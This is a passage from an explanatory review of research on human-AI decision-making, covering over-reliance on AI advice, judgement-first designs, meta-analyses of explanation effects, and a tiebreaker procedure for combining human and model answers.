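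Designers therefore can't assume that restricting explanations to senior staff is safe. A junior doctor has more to gain from correct advice but less knowledge to check it, so the overall effect depends on how often the model is wrong.

### Asking for a judgement first

One remedy for over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. One required people to give their own answer first. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

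An experiment by Spillner and colleagues suggests why explanations alone may not be enough. They asked people recruited online to predict whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. The AI's suggestion in that case matched everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on.

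Participants generally took a little over half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Chanda and colleagues' 2025 eye-tracking data show a similar pattern in professionals. Dermatologists' eyes paused at over a third more points when they disagreed with the system, whether or not it gave an explanation.

However, making a first judgement doesn't always stop people from following wrong advice. The physicians who used CORA all answered before seeing its advice, but they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Showing the AI's advice second can also lead people to ignore it when it is right. Jackson and colleagues found one study that tested the order, and clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

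In a newer trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to consult an AI before forming their own opinion, consult it afterwards, or use conventional resources. Both AI groups made better diagnoses than the third group. Forming an opinion first is probably most useful where wrong advice would do serious harm and people tend to accept it too readily, but it could lead to worse decisions if they tend to reject good advice.

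### Pooling hundreds of results

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 effect sizes and found no significant effect of explanations. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many experiments, so it can detect effects that individual studies miss. An effect size is a single measured difference, such as the gain in accuracy in one condition of an experiment, and one experiment can produce several.

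The same team's newer analysis seems to point the other way. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI, extract the results and update the analysis as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

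The analysis measures every gain against people who had no AI, so this p-value is not evidence of an incremental effect. The analysis would count a result like the neurosurgeons' as a gain of 6.0 points, not 0.8.

*AutoAnalysis* examines whether such gains tend to be larger in conditions where the AI gave explanations. Those conditions may also differ in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains when the AI was better than people at the task (p = 0.007) and when the participants were not crowdworkers (p < 0.001). If researchers more often included explanations in experiments with strong models or motivated participants, explanations would be associated with larger gains even if they had no effect.

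The team analysed each characteristic separately and did not adjust for the number tested. They describe these results as exploratory and say they don't establish causes. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

The 2024 result has a similar limitation, because a comparison between experiments can miss a real benefit if researchers mostly tested explanations on tasks where people had little to gain. To estimate how much explanations add, a meta-analysis would need to pool only experiments that compared the same predictions with and without explanations.

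*AutoAnalysis* also compared people using AI with either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. In the 171 effect sizes that allowed this comparison, people using AI did worse by 0.35 standard deviations. On average, people did better with AI than without it but did not make full use of it.

### Combining judgements without advice

People might make better use of an AI if they did not have to judge its advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure with recorded answers from earlier experiments and compared it with giving people the AI's advice.

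Simple formulas describe the accuracy of the two approaches. Let h be the accuracy of a person alone and m the accuracy of the model. When the person and the model disagree, the person adopts a share r of the model's correct advice and a share w of its wrong advice.

accuracy with advice = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − w) + (1 − h)mr

accuracy with a tiebreaker = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

The term hm covers cases where the person and the model are both right at the start. The next term covers cases where only the person is right, and the last covers cases where only the model is right.

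Across ten datasets, people who were wrong adopted the model's correct advice only 34% of the time, and people who were right kept their answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong. At these rates, if people are right 75% of the time and the model 80%, giving people the model's advice yields 78.8% accuracy, while having a tiebreaker settle disagreements yields 86.3%.

The formula overestimates the tiebreaker's accuracy because it assumes that people and models make unrelated mistakes, when they often get the same cases wrong. In the real data, tiebreakers agreed with the model in 71% of cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of cases where it was wrong. With these rates, the tiebreaker's accuracy in the example falls to 81.3%. An explanation could match this accuracy by raising the share of correct advice that people adopt from 34% to about 46%, without making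 them adopt more wrong advice.

In the recorded data, the tiebreaker procedure beat unexplained advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Berger and colleagues also compared it with 16 conditions that they classed as explained advice. It did better than 11 of them, about the same as two and worse than three. All three losses came from Lai and Tan's hotel-review study, where people alone were barely better than chance and so made poor tiebreakers.

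The 16 conditions only loosely test explained advice. Seven came from the hotel study, and these included random highlights, a statement of the model's accuracy with no explanation, and three conditions that showed an explanation but no prediction. Only one of the 16 involved professionals, the clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study. For them, the tiebreaker procedure was about 3 points more accurate.

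The procedure also needs more people, because 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, went to a tiebreaker. A fairer comparison would let professionals who receive AI advice consult a colleague equally often. A hospital could reserve its senior specialists for the disagreements, as Berger and colleagues suggest, but a doctor covering several wards at night may have nobody to ask.
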